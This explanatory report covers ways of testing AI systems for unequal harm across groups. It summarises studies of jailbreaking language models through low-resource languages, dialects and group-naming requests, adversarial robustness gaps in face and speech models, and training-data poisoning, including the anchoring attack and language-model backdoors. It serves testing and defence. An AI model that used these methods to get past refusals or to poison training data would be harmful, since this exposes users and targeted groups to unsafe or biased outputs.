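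Claude Sonnet 4 is the clearest counterexample to the idea that English is always the best protected language. On HarmBench, English tied with Swahili as its least safe language, with 12 unsafe answers out of 200 (6 per cent), compared with three in Bengali. On AdvBench, only two of its 520 English answers were unsafe. These counts are too small to be more than weak evidence that the model is really less safe in English, but they are a good reason to include English in every test.

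Across the models and languages, Atil and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.70 between general accuracy and the rate of unsafe answers on HarmBench. A value of −1 would mean that the two rankings are exactly reversed. Part of the correlation may reflect differences between models, since a stronger model tends to be both more accurate and better at refusing. Low accuracy in a language is still an easily measured warning sign, and a tester with a small budget could start with the languages where a model does worst on ordinary tasks.

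GPT-4o judged the answers in this study, including its own. Native speakers labelled samples to check the judgements in every language except Swahili, so the Swahili figures are the least certain. The rates also exclude invalid answers and do not measure how often models wrongly refused harmless requests.

The later study *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) found much smaller differences for commercial models. It tested seven of them in English, Afrikaans, Kiswahili (Swahili), isiXhosa and isiZulu. Only DeepSeek's model gave harmful answers to more than 10 per cent of plain requests, with 17.4 per cent in isiZulu and 13.0 per cent in Kiswahili. Every model had its lowest rate in English, but the effect of language on harmful answers was not statistically significant. Marx and Dunaiski contrast their results with a 2023 finding of 83 per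 cent for an older OpenAI model in Kiswahili. They used only 47 requests, so 17.4 per cent is about eight answers, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent.

The pattern changes when someone tries to get around a model's refusals, or jailbreak it. Atil and colleagues found that English was the safest language for plain requests but the least safe under one of the two jailbreak methods they tried. In Marx and Dunaiski's longer adversarial conversations, the share of harmful responses ranged across models from 53 to 84 per cent in English and from 42 to 71 per cent in Kiswahili. Models presumably follow elaborate prompts better in English, including the harmful parts.

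An attacker whose jailbreak already works in English has little reason to switch languages, so the gap on plain requests is most useful to people with no special skill, who need only a translation tool. The gap matters most for small open models. The models in both studies are old, so an owner can use these figures to choose what to test, but not to estimate the risk of a current model.

### Dialects

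*What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?* (Xu, 2026) tested whether unfamiliar forms of Chinese alone weaken language models' refusals. Earlier work had reported a successful attack in classical Chinese, a written form no longer spoken, but that attack also used software to search for effective wording. Xu separated the effects of the language and the search for classical Chinese, Shanghainese and Cantonese, using 50 requests per condition on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner.

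Plain requests succeeded 0 to 8 per cent of the time, whether in English, Mandarin or one of the three other forms. With the search added, success rose to between 98 and 100 per cent, even in standard Mandarin. An unfamiliar form was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the attack to succeed, but it did affect how many queries the search needed. Against GPT-4o, the average was 2.6 in classical Chinese and 5.1 in Cantonese. A tester who tries only an optimised attack in a dialect could easily blame the dialect for a weakness that also exists in standard Mandarin.

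### Requests that name a group

In *BiasJailbreak*, Lee and Seong (2024) sent language models harmful requests that differed only in a word placing the user in a marginalised or privileged group. They had each model generate its own list of these words.

All nine models in the main comparison complied more often when the word named a marginalised group. GPT-4o complied 54.7 per cent of the time for marginalised groups, 41.9 per cent for privileged groups and 46.0 per cent with no group word. For Llama 3, the rates were 6.5, 3.0 and 5.0 per cent. The ratio of the marginalised-group rate to the privileged-group rate was higher for Llama 3 (2.2) than for GPT-4o (1.3), but an attacker would still have succeeded far more often with GPT-4o.

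Lee and Seong suspected that safety training had caused the difference, but they acknowledged that the models' original training data could also be responsible. Their scoring checked only whether an answer opened with a standard refusal phrase, so a harmless answer without one could count as a successful attack. Part of the gap might therefore reflect more refusals for privileged groups rather than more harmful answers for marginalised ones.

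They also tested adding an instruction to treat groups equally as a defence. For Llama 2, it reduced both success rates and cut the gap between them from 8.8 to 2.9 points. For Phi-mini and Qwen2, the gap shrank partly because the success rate rose for privileged groups, from 16.7 to 19.0 per cent for Qwen2. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that protection for these groups became weaker.

These results may not apply to current models, since every model tested dates from 2024 or earlier. Later studies of plain requests in several languages don't show whether the effect persists, because they did not vary the group. An owner can find out by repeating the comparison on the current model and having people read the answers.

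### A test plan

The tester should begin with parallel prompts, the same set of requests in every language. If the requests differed between languages, the tester couldn't separate the effect of the language from the difficulty of the requests. Each harmful request should have a harmless counterpart on a similar subject, such as a question about how to store a dangerous chemical safely. In tests across groups, the wording should be identical except for the group named.

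Native speakers should correct the translations and label the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Each language needs more than one speaker, because the success rates of individual isiZulu speakers in Marx and Dunaiski's adversarial conversations ranged from 29 to 79 per cent. They attribute human testers' higher success rates mainly to better translation. But human testers also raised the English rate by 15 points, and English needed no translation, so some of the increase must come from people adapting to the model's replies. Testers should therefore measure fixed prompts before letting people improvise, and report the two results separately.

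Unsafe answers and wrongful refusals need separate counts, and so do unrelated answers. The next table, with invented figures, shows why.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| 200 harmful requests: unsafe answers | 8 | 8 |
| 200 harmful requests: refusals | 188 | 122 |
| 200 harmful requests: unrelated answers | 4 | 70 |
| 200 harmless requests: wrongful refusals | 8 | 46 |

The unsafe rate is 4 per cent in both languages, yet the model serves speakers of language B much worse. Among answers that addressed the request, 8 of 130 (6.2 per cent) were unsafe in language B, against 4.1 per cent in language A. If a new version understood language B better, some of the unrelated answers could become unsafe ones, raising the overall unsafe rate for that language.

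Small samples need intervals. If k of n answers are unsafe and p = k/n, the Wilson 95 per cent interval, which Xu also uses, runs between the two values of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

With no unsafe answers to 50 requests, the interval is 0 to 7.1 per cent, and with four it is 3.2 to 18.8 per cent. The intervals overlap, so a difference of this size is weak evidence of a gap. To bring the upper limit down to 1 per cent, a tester needs about 380 requests with no unsafe answers.

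Parallel prompts make the comparison more precise because the tester can count the requests on which two languages differ. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 12 unsafe answers in English and three in Bengali. If the three requests that failed in Bengali also failed in English, the languages differ on nine requests, with English worse on all of them, and chance would produce a split that lopsided about 0.4 per cent of the time. If none of the failures overlapped, the split is 12 to 3, and chance would produce one that lopsided about 3.5 per cent of the time. When nine languages are compared with English, at least one such result is quite likely to occur by chance, so the tester should repeat a surprising comparison on new requests.

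The tester should also ask each question several times at the settings users will have. Atil and colleagues used a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer every time, which helps other researchers repeat the work. But an attacker can keep asking until one answer gets through.

The same plan works for moderation, with posts instead of requests. The harmless half should include posts that quote abuse to condemn it. On test accounts, and with the platform's permission, the tester can report matched harmless posts, first once each and later many times. If removals rise with the number of reports, and rise faster for one group, a hostile crowd could get that group's harmless posts removed by reporting them in large numbers. The platform should then stop treating the number of reports as evidence that a post broke the rules.

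## Measuring which groups are easier to attack

Two groups can have the same error rate on unaltered inputs and still have a robustness gap, a difference in how easily an attacker can change the system's output for their members. A tester who counts only errors on unaltered inputs, such as false matches in a face check or unsafe answers to plain requests, will miss this gap.

### Distance to the decision boundary

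A classifier in effect divides all possible inputs into regions, each with its own answer, separated by decision boundaries. A small change to a photograph moves it a short distance, and the answer changes if the photograph crosses a boundary. Accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary each photograph lies, so a model can be equally accurate for two groups even if most photographs of one group lie just on the correct side.

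Researchers often measure distance by squaring the change in each colour value, adding the squares and taking the square root. In a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels, with values between 0 and 1, a distance of 0.5 can change every value by about 0.0045. That is roughly one step on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, too little for anyone to see.

Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, gave the name robustness bias to a situation in which one group's members lie significantly closer to the decision boundary, or farther from it, than everyone else. Their measure uses a radius τ, which stands for the largest change the attacker can make. For a group P, with d for the distance from an input to the nearest boundary, it is

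RB(P, τ) = | Pr(d > τ | in P, correctly classified) − Pr(d > τ | not in P, correctly classified) |

In this invented example, a model classifies 90 per cent of the photographs correctly in each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correctly classified | 900 | 900 |
| Correct and more than 0.1 from the boundary | 880 | 850 |
| Correct and more than 0.5 from the boundary | 720 | 450 |
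| Correct and more than 2 from the boundary | 90 | 81 |

At a radius of 0.5, the shares are 720/900 = 0.80 for group A and 450/900 = 0.50 for group B, so robustness bias is 0.30. An attacker limited to changes of that size could flip the answer for 20 per cent of group A's correctly classified photographs and 50 per cent of group B's. At a radius of 0.1 the bias is only 0.03, because almost all photographs in both groups withstand such small changes, and at 2 it is 0.01, because almost none withstand such large ones. The tester should therefore take the radius from the threat model before looking at any results.

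Nanda and colleagues also use a summary score across all radii. For each radius, they plot the share of a group's photographs that are both correctly classified and beyond that radius, then compare the area under the curve with the area for everyone else. Misclassified photographs lower this share, so the score mixes robustness with accuracy. Suppose group C has 600 correctly classified photographs out of 1,000, and 480 of those 600 lie beyond 0.5. Its correct photographs are as hard to attack as group A's (80 per cent lie beyond 0.5 in both groups), but at that radius its curve is at 0.48, close to group B's 0.45. The first formula, with accuracy reported separately, is better for finding groups that are easier to attack.

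### Estimating the distance

A short calculation gives the exact distance for a simple linear model. Calculating it exactly is not feasible for a large neural network, so Nanda and colleagues used two kinds of estimate.

One way to estimate the distance to the nearest boundary is to attack the model. If the attack finds an altered photograph that changes the model's answer, the distance from the original to that photograph is an upper bound. An attack called DeepFool treats the model as if it were linear near the photograph. If the correct answer leads the runner-up by 2 points, and the lead shrinks by 4 points per unit of distance in the steepest direction, the boundary should be about 0.5 away. Real boundaries curve, so DeepFool moves the photograph and recalculates until the answer changes. The other attack in the study, by Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest change that alters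 the answer.

Randomized smoothing gives a lower bound on how much a photograph must change before its classification changes. It adds random noise to many copies of the photograph, runs the model on each copy, and takes the most common answer. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), no change smaller than s × Φ⁻¹(p) can alter this majority answer. Here s is the strength of the noise, p is a cautious estimate of the share of noisy copies that get the majority answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With s = 0.25, the guaranteed distance is 0.32 when p is 0.90 and 0.58 when p is 0.99. The guarantee can fail with a small probability that the tester sets in advance, and the method gives no answer if p is one half or less.

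The two estimates can disagree about which group is weaker. An attack may get stuck for one group, making the measured distance far too long. Smoothing also changes the model, since the guarantee applies to the majority vote over noisy copies of the input and not to the original classifier. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) proved in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* that smoothing can shrink some decision regions and so create new gaps between groups. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, accuracy with light noise ranged from about 67 per cent for cats to 92 per cent for automobiles. With heavy noise, it ranged from 22 per cent for cats to 68 per cent for ships.

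A tester can get firmer evidence by applying both methods to the same smoothed model. Suppose an attack within the chosen radius succeeds on half of group B's correctly classified photographs, while smoothing guarantees that 70 per cent of group A's are safe from any attack within that radius. Then at least 50 per cent of group B's photographs are open to attack, and at most 30 per cent of group A's are. The true gap on these photographs is at least 20 percentage points, even if the attack misses some vulnerable photographs and smoothing fails to certify some safe ones, apart from the small chance that a guarantee fails.

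### The first experiments

Nanda and colleagues tested five common image networks, plus some smaller ones, on CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100, and two sets of face photographs, Adience and UTKFace. For the faces, the networks had to predict an age band. The researchers divided the pictures by output class and, for the faces, also by sex or race, which gave 151 groups in all.

On UTKFace, photographs of people labelled black or aged 40 to 60 tended to be less robust in every fully trained model, while those of people labelled Asian or aged under 15 were more robust. Sex made hardly any difference on Adience. Some other groups were weak in one model and strong in another, so robustness depended on the model as well as the data. In networks first trained on general photographs, some gaps were already visible after one pass through the face data, which suggests that they came partly from the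 earlier training.

Nanda and colleagues checked their estimates against exact distances from a linear model. The attacks matched the exact calculation on whether a group was weaker or stronger than the rest for 125 of the 151 groups (83 per cent), and smoothing matched it for 101 (67 per cent). Guessing would be right about half the time. The two attacks gave the same result 94 per cent of the time on the five networks, but they may make the same mistakes.

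This evidence came from benchmark datasets, and the models were not very accurate. They chose the right age band for 66 to 71 per cent of UTKFace photographs and about half of those in Adience. The group comparisons used the summary score that counts errors as unsafe, so lower accuracy without any attack may partly explain why faces labelled black appeared easier to attack.

Dooley (2022), one of the study's lead authors, later reported in *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* that several commercial face detectors made more errors on noisy pictures of people who were older, darker-skinned, masculine-presenting or dimly lit. The noise imitated natural faults, such as those of a poor camera. An attacker would choose the changes to a picture, so the groups might rank differently under attack.

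### Fine detail in the image

Nayak, Rawal and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Approach to Measure Sample-level Adversarial Vulnerability*, argued that distance from the decision boundary alone can't show how vulnerable a picture is. On CIFAR-10, they found pictures at similar distances that took very different numbers of attack steps to fool the model. They proposed also measuring how much the model relies on high-frequency features, the fine texture and sharp edges that many attacks alter.

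To do this, they split each picture into 32 frequency bands and removed them, starting with the finest detail, until the model changed its answer. A higher band number means the model relies more on fine detail. In a model trained to resist attacks, the answer changed at band 9.4 on average for the most vulnerable class and 1.1 for the least vulnerable. Accuracy under attack was 16.4 per cent for the most vulnerable class and 64.8 per cent for the least vulnerable.

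The objection matters most when extra steps are hard for the attacker to take, for instance when a hidden system limits the number of queries. Someone with a full copy of the model can easily run more steps and will care mainly about whether a small enough change exists. Nayak and colleagues also estimated distances with attacks, so some pictures that seemed equally far from the boundary may not have been. And they compared classes of objects, so their results don't show whether reliance on fine detail explains any gap between groups of people.

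### Protected groups in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has moved from tiny pixel changes to alterations a real person could make. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, digitally drew stubble, moustaches, lipstick and eye make-up on photographs of children. They measured the flip rate, which is the share of children a model had correctly judged to be under 13 but judged to be 13 or older after the change. Like the formula for robustness bias, the flip rate leaves out people the model had already got wrong.

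On average across seven models, drawn-on stubble flipped the prediction for 24.0 per cent of Indian children, 23.7 per cent of Black children and 13.9 per cent of East Asian children. The ranking depended on the alteration. Lipstick, for example, flipped predictions for slightly more white children than Indian children. Girls had higher flip rates than boys for all four alterations, but the difference was clear for eye make-up (4.8 against 2.4 per cent) and tiny for moustaches (2.0 against 1.9 per cent). The group figures did not include margins of error.

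The children in this comparison were 3 to 9 years old. Children of 11 or 12, who are more likely to try to get past an age check, start closer to the boundary and would probably succeed more often. Sarridis and colleagues note reports of children getting past age checks with a fake moustache, so there is field evidence for the method, but the gaps between groups are benchmark results from simulated make-up.

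A robustness gap can be hard to separate from an error gap. In the speech recognition study *ACES*, for example, Parekh (2026) added inaudible noise of equal strength to recordings in seven English accents. The gap between the best and worst accents' word error rates grew from 21.3 to 29.7 percentage points, and to 31.8 when the attack targeted features that distinguish accents. An attack on random features produced a gap of 30.9 points, so targeting accent features added little.

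Under the ordinary attack, the error rate rose from 19.4 to 28.4 per cent for US speakers and from 40.7 to 56.7 per cent for Indian speakers. The increase for Indian speakers was larger in percentage points (16 against 9) but smaller in proportion to the starting rate (39 per cent against 46 per cent). The system makes more errors on Indian-accented speech under attack, but whether that speech is easier to attack depends on whether the tester compares absolute or proportional increases.

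A group that is harder to attack isn't always better off. *FairDeFace* (2025) tested tools meant to protect people's privacy by altering their photographs to fool face recognition. Most of the tools worked least well for Black men, whom the recognition systems verified at high rates.

### How the measurement goes wrong

A weak attack makes a model look safer than it is. When Sarridis and colleagues replaced their drawn moustaches with realistic ones from an image generator, the average flip rate rose from 2.5 to 15.7 per cent, and for stubble and beards it rose from 20.8 to 36.3 per cent. An attack that gets stuck more often on one group can also create a false gap or hide a real one. The tester should run several attacks from several starting points, keep the shortest distance found for each input, and increase the effort until the gap stops changing. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*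 (2026), a study of income predictions, lists using only one starting point per attack as a limitation.

Small groups can produce large gaps in attack success by chance. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) altered photographs of celebrities so that models would mistake them for other celebrities. The attack succeeded 62 per cent of the time between white celebrities, but no more than 29 per cent in any pairing that involved a Black celebrity. Each of these groups had only three people, which the paper warns is too few to support meaningful conclusions. Using many photographs of each person or many models doesn't solve this, because one unusual face can still dominate the result.

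*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) gives a formula for the possible error in a robustness score that runs from 0 to about 1.25. With ten classes and 1,000 pictures in each, every class's score should be within 0.069 of its true value, with 95 per cent confidence. The gap between two classes could be off by almost 0.14, which is more than the smallest gap the paper reports on CIFAR-10 (0.11). With 50 pictures per class, each score could be off by 0.31. Actual errors are usually smaller than these limits, but a tester with 50 people per group should expect to detect only large gaps.

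Averages can hide which people are most at risk. Suppose an attack succeeds against 10 of 100 younger women, 50 of 100 older women, 50 of 100 younger men and 10 of 100 older men. The success rate is 30 per cent for women, men, younger people and older people. The differences appear only when age and sex are considered together. Broad labels can also hide differences within a group. *FIDA* (2026), which measured a backdoor attack separately for five race groups, suggests that lower accuracy in the group labelled "Other" may reflect the mixture of people in it.

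An average over models can mislead too, so an owner needs the group figures for the model they run. On the photographs that Sarridis and colleagues used to compare groups, drawn stubble flipped one model's predictions for 61.4 per cent of children and another's for 1.4 per cent.

Much of the research on "robust fairness" compares output classes, the answers a model can give, rather than protected groups. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) found large differences between CIFAR-10 classes after adversarial training, and suggested that a face identification system might likewise protect ethnic communities unequally. Shah and colleagues also treat class gaps as a fairness issue. Cats were the weakest class in 13 of their 17 CIFAR-10 models, probably because cats look like dogs. Such a gap can be a security problem because, as *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) points out, an attacker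 can pick the weakest class. But a gap between classes doesn't show how a model treats different groups of people.

Sometimes the classes a model predicts are also protected groups, as in the ethnicity classifier attacked in *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (Mithila, 2026) and the age bands in the UTKFace experiments. The band for people aged 40 to 60 has a neighbouring band on either side, while the band for children under 15 has only one, so the way the researchers divided the ages may explain part of the difference in robustness. This division could also affect the comparison by race if one race's photographs include more people from a less robust age band. Testers can check for this by comparing races within each age band, but they need a record of each person's race separate from the label the model predicts.

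## Protecting training data against attacks that increase bias

In fairness poisoning, an attacker adds or changes training records to widen the gap in how a model treats protected groups. *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) suggests that attackers might want to profit from biased credit decisions, or to make a government agency's model look unfair and so discredit it. The evidence that such attacks work comes from experiments on research datasets, not from real-world incidents.

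### An optimisation inside an optimisation

The attacker chooses records but has no direct control over the model. Write D for the clean records, P for the added ones, and θ* for the parameters that training produces from both. The attacker's problem is to

choose P to maximise Gap(θ*), where θ* = Train(D ∪ P),

while keeping |P| ≤ ε|D| and accuracy close to what it would be without P.

The budget ε is the number of added records divided by the number of clean ones, so ε = 0.1 means one added record for every ten clean ones. The problem has two levels because the owner trains the model to make few errors on the data they receive, and the attacker has to choose records by anticipating the result. Testing every possible set of records would require a new training run for each, and the published methods differ mainly in how they avoid this.

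### How the methods developed

Solans and colleagues used gradients to widen the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. They measured the gap as the ratio of the two rates, which should be at least 0.8 under a rule of thumb from US employment regulators. They calculated how a small change to one record added to the training data would alter the trained parameters, and how the new parameters would alter the gap. They then shifted the record's values in the direction that widened the gap, and repeated the calculation.

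On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, the attack's effect grew as attackers added more records. Attackers without access to the real model could prepare their records using a substitute model, but above a budget of about 20 per cent the results became erratic and accuracy dropped enough to reveal the attack. Records prepared against logistic regression, a simple linear model, had less effect on decision trees and random forests.

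An owner could miss some of the extra errors. On the synthetic data, the disadvantaged group's rate of wrongful refusals fell, but the favoured group's rate of wrongful approvals rose by more. An owner who tracked only wrongful refusals in the disadvantaged group would have seen an improvement.

Mehrabi and colleagues tested two further kinds of attack on a German credit dataset, a survey of drug use and COMPAS, with budgets of up to 100 per cent and sex as the protected attribute. Their influence attack also uses gradients, to increase both classification errors and the correlation between a person's sex and their position relative to the decision boundary. A weight sets the balance between the two.

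The anchoring attack needs no gradients. It places added records next to a real one from the same group and gives them the opposite label. It adds men with favourable labels near a man with an unfavourable one, and women with unfavourable labels near a woman with a favourable one. This moves the decision boundary, so the model misclassifies real people who resemble those two. The influence attack widened the gaps most, while anchoring usually did less damage to accuracy. Both attacks kept the added records within the range an anomaly detector would accept.

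The Proportional Fairness Attack, which Chan and Tong published in 2025, needs only a model's predictions, so it also works on models without gradients, such as decision trees. The attacker trains a substitute model and looks for people whose predicted outcome differs from the one the attacker wants for their group. The attacker then adds copies of their records, labeled with the wanted outcome, retrains the substitute and repeats the process. The attacker uses an estimate of the gap between groups to choose which group receives the next batch of copies.

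### The naive Bayes theorem

Chan and Tong support their method with a proof about naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each feature of a person as separate evidence. For a person in group s with features x₁ to x_K, it gives each possible label y the score

P(Y=y) × P(S=s | Y=y) × P(X₁=x₁ | Y=y) × … × P(X_K=x_K | Y=y)

and predicts the label with the higher score. Groups and labels both take the values 0 and 1, so a prediction can equal the person's group label.

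If the model approves everyone in group 1 and rejects everyone in group 0, the demographic parity difference is 1 − 0 = 1. Among people who deserve approval, the model approves all of group 1 and none of group 0, so the gap in true positive rates is 1. The same happens among people who deserve rejection, so the gap in false positive rates is also 1. The equalized odds difference is therefore 1 as well.

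To push the model there, the attacker adds group 1 records labelled 1 and group 0 records labelled 0, in numbers that make the two labels equally common. The attacker fills in the other features at random. For any person, divide the score of the label that matches their group by the score of the other label. The result is a product of three ratios:

- The ratio of label frequencies is 1, because the labels are equally common.
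- The ratio of group frequencies grows without limit. For a member of group 1, nearly all records labelled 1 now come from their group, while their group's share of the records labelled 0 shrinks towards zero.
- The ratio for the other features approaches 1, because the random values swamp any link between features and labels.

The product grows without limit, so with enough added records the matching label wins for everybody, whatever their other features.

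An invented example shows how many records an attacker might need to add. Of 1,000 clean records, 500 have label 1 and 500 have label 0. Group 1 accounts for 300 of the records labelled 1 and 200 of those labelled 0, so the group ratio for its members starts at 300/200 = 1.5. Adding 50 records of each kind, a budget of 10 per cent of the clean data, raises the ratio only to 350/200 = 1.75. Adding 500 of each kind raises it to 4, and 9,500 of each raises it to 49. If a person's other features favoured label 0 by a factor of 10, a ratio of 4 would not change the prediction unless the random records had also weakened that evidence.

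The proof needs an unlimited number of added records, so it can't support the claim in Chan and Tong's abstract that a "small fraction" is enough. They based that claim on their experiments.

The theorem doesn't show that the attack would be stealthy, either. Chan and Tong's group and label counts imply that a model that always predicted the group label would be right for about 51 per cent of the COMPAS records, 59 per cent of the drug records and 62 per cent of the German credit records. Anyone who measured the model's accuracy on clean data would probably notice the problem.

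### What the 2025 experiments show

For their main results table, Chan and Tong added as many poisoned records as clean ones, up to 5,771 for COMPAS. The next table gives their COMPAS results for the new attack and for random anchoring, in the version that selects the most unfair outcome.

| Model | Anchoring: accuracy (points) | Anchoring: equalized odds difference | New attack: accuracy (points) | New attack: equalized odds difference |
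|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | −6.5 | +0.37 | −41.9 | +0.78 |
| Logistic regression | −13.4 | +0.67 | −28.1 | +0.77 |
| Decision tree | −1.7 | −0.04 | −30.6 | +0.78 |
| Nearest neighbours | −5.5 | +0.05 | −4.4 | +0.16 |

The new attack's clearest advantage is on decision trees, where anchoring did not widen the gap. On logistic regression, it widened the gap by only about 0.1 more than anchoring did and lowered accuracy by almost 15 points more.

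Across all three datasets, accuracy fell by 4 to 42 points and the equalized odds difference rose by 0.16 to 0.83, reaching its maximum possible value of 1 in four of the twelve combinations of dataset and model. Nearest neighbours on COMPAS had the smallest change in both measures, and every other combination lost at least 18 points of accuracy.

Chan and Tong report that their attack also outperformed older ones at most smaller budgets. This is good evidence that their attack is stronger, but much weaker evidence that a few records can cause extreme unfairness without being noticed. They leave for future work the case where the attacker's substitute model differs from the victim's, so their results probably overstate how well the attack would work.

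### How a fairness constraint can help the attacker

Developers often reduce an error gap by adding a fairness constraint, a rule that the gap on the training data must stay below a set limit. *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (Chang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) found that attackers can exploit this rule.

Ordinary training gives each record equal weight, so a few strange records in a small group have little effect. An equalized odds constraint compares the error rates of cells, where a cell is all the records with one combination of group and label. Small cells count as much as large ones in this comparison, and a few records can greatly change a small cell's error rate.

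In a training set of 10,000 records, 500 come from one group, and 50 of those have the group's rarer label. An attacker adds 100 more records from that group with that label.

| | Before | After | Attacker's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 10,000 | 10,100 | 1% |
| The group | 500 | 600 | 17% |
| The group's rarer label | 50 | 150 | 67% |

Suppose the model gets 5 of the 50 genuine records in the cell wrong, and all 100 of the added ones. The measured error rate in the cell is then 105/150, or 70 per cent. If the larger group's error rate for the same label is 10 per cent, training with a constraint has to close a gap of 60 points. Without a constraint, the added records may have little effect on training because they are only 1 per cent of the data.

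Training can fit the added records, which may make predictions less accurate for real people in the cell, or it can make more errors on the larger group. If that group has 3,000 records with the label, raising its error rate from 10 to 70 per cent would add 1,800 errors. Training would probably do some of both.

Chang and colleagues saw both effects on COMPAS. Unconstrained models got almost every poisoned record wrong, which means the models did not fit those records. A model with a strict constraint got about 20 per cent of them right at a budget of 10 per cent, and nearly 40 per cent at a budget of 20 per cent. Its accuracy fell most for the larger group.

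The next table shows the COMPAS results at a budget of 10 per cent. The attacker could choose only real records with their true labels from a separate pool, and mostly chose records from the smallest cell. The gap is the equalized odds difference on clean test data.

| Limit on the training gap | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, poisoned | Gap, clean | Gap, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 87.6% | 0.21 | 0.26 |
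| 0.1 | 94.0% | 80.6% | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 93.5% | 73.1% | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 87.4% | 71.6% | 0.07 | 0.53 |

The stricter the constraint, the more unfair the poisoned model became. The attacker's tailoring of records to constrained models doesn't fully explain this, because the records chosen to attack the unconstrained model also harmed the model with a limit of 0.01, cutting its accuracy to 78.0 per cent and raising its gap to 0.30.

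However, the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary data. Chang and colleagues first removed the 40 per cent of COMPAS records that were hardest to classify and put them in the attacker's pool. Removing them raised accuracy on clean data from about 67 to 94 per cent and shrank the smallest cell from about 17 to 7.2 per cent of the data. On Adult, a larger census dataset from which they removed only 10 per cent of records, choosing real records did much less harm. At the 0.01 limit, the most damaging selection lowered accuracy from 93.8 to 91.7 per cent and raised the gap from 0.04 to 0.12.

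These results are a reason to inspect the smallest cells before imposing a fairness constraint. Dropping the constraint is not a good response, because the gap on clean COMPAS data was more than three times as large without one as with the 0.01 limit.

They also show why an owner should consider the number of records an attacker can poison, not just the percentage. Similarly, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor language models of every size tested, although the largest models trained on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest.

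### Why overall accuracy is not a sufficient check

If poisoning affects only one group, overall accuracy can't fall by more than that group's share of the test data. In the example with 10,000 records, a model could misclassify every member of the group and lose at most 5 points of accuracy. If it misclassified only the members with the group's rarer label, it would lose at most half a point.

*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) demonstrated such an attack on a model that classifies vehicles, where trucks made up about 3 per cent of the training data. After the researchers relabelled 48 trucks as cars, the model misclassified about 96 per cent of trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6 per cent. Those 48 labels were 0.5 per cent of the training set but roughly a sixth of the trucks. The study concerned vehicles, but the same arithmetic applies to a small protected group of people.

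Training methods can only partly correct for corrupted data, so data owners should try to catch bad records before training. The four checks below start with the one that needs the fewest resources and end with the most informative.

### Provenance

Before merging sources, the owner should record who supplied each record, when, and by what route. Without this information, a bad source is very hard to remove later. A sudden batch of records about one small group from new accounts deserves a closer look even if each record seems normal.

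Many organisations can't easily do this for language models. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they typically rely on crowdsourcing or open-source communities for examples of instructions and responses, and that such data is difficult to vet.

Provenance checks miss a dishonest insider, such as the developer in Solans and colleagues' hypothetical example of a tool that predicts reoffending. They also miss biased selection by a legitimate supplier. Every record in the attack summarised in the last table was real and correctly labelled, so the owner should ask how a supplier chose its records and what it left out. In federated learning, where several organisations train a model without pooling their data, no one may be able to inspect the records.

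Training text written by another model needs a record of which model wrote it and what instructions it was given. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, showed that harmless-looking text can pass on a chosen stereotype. They weakened one model's safety training, put a stereotype in its instructions, and had it produce stories and computer code. Filters then removed every example that referred to the stereotyped group. Models trained on the remaining examples still became more biased against that group, and Cho and colleagues report almost no change in the models' general abilities.

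Stories had a much stronger effect than code, and mathematical text had no meaningful effect. The effect was also usually stronger when both models came from the same family. A statistical screen flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. It caught all six datasets with a religious stereotype but only one of six with a gender stereotype. The screen works only if the owner already knows which stereotype to look for.

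### Counts by group and label

The owner should compare the number of records in each cell with the number in earlier batches, or with what is known about the population. In the example, the attack increases the total by 1 per cent, which nobody would notice, but triples the number of records in the smallest cell.

Anchoring and the Proportional Fairness Attack change these counts in a recognisable way. Both add favourable labels for the favoured group and unfavourable labels for the other, which strengthens the link between group and label. A count of labels alone could look normal because the added favourable and unfavourable labels partly cancel out.

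An unusual number of records from one group is a reason to investigate before deleting any. A small group's records may have tripled because an outreach campaign worked, and removing the new records would leave the model with fewer examples of people for whom it already performs poorly.

Counting records by group and label doesn't detect an attacker who replaces records instead of adding them, or who changes other features but leaves the group and label alone. The counts also don't cover groups that the owner doesn't record, and subpopulation poisoning can target any part of the population. Counting wouldn't have caught the biased stories either, because they never mentioned the group.

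### Retraining without suspect sources

If a source looks suspicious, the owner can retrain the model without it and compare the two models' error rates for each group on trusted data. The error rate in a small cell can shift by chance, so the owner should repeat both training runs several times. As a comparison, the owner can also retrain after removing the same number of randomly chosen records from the same cell. If the gap between groups shrinks only when the suspect source is removed, the source is probably responsible, though whoever supplied the records may have been careless rather than malicious.

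This check fails when the attacker spreads the records across many accounts. If 100 records come from 100 accounts, removing any one account changes almost nothing, so the owner should first group accounts that share a registration date, a device or copied text. The result is also hard to interpret when the suspect source supplied most of the genuine records for a group, because removing it may widen the gap by leaving the model with less data on that group.

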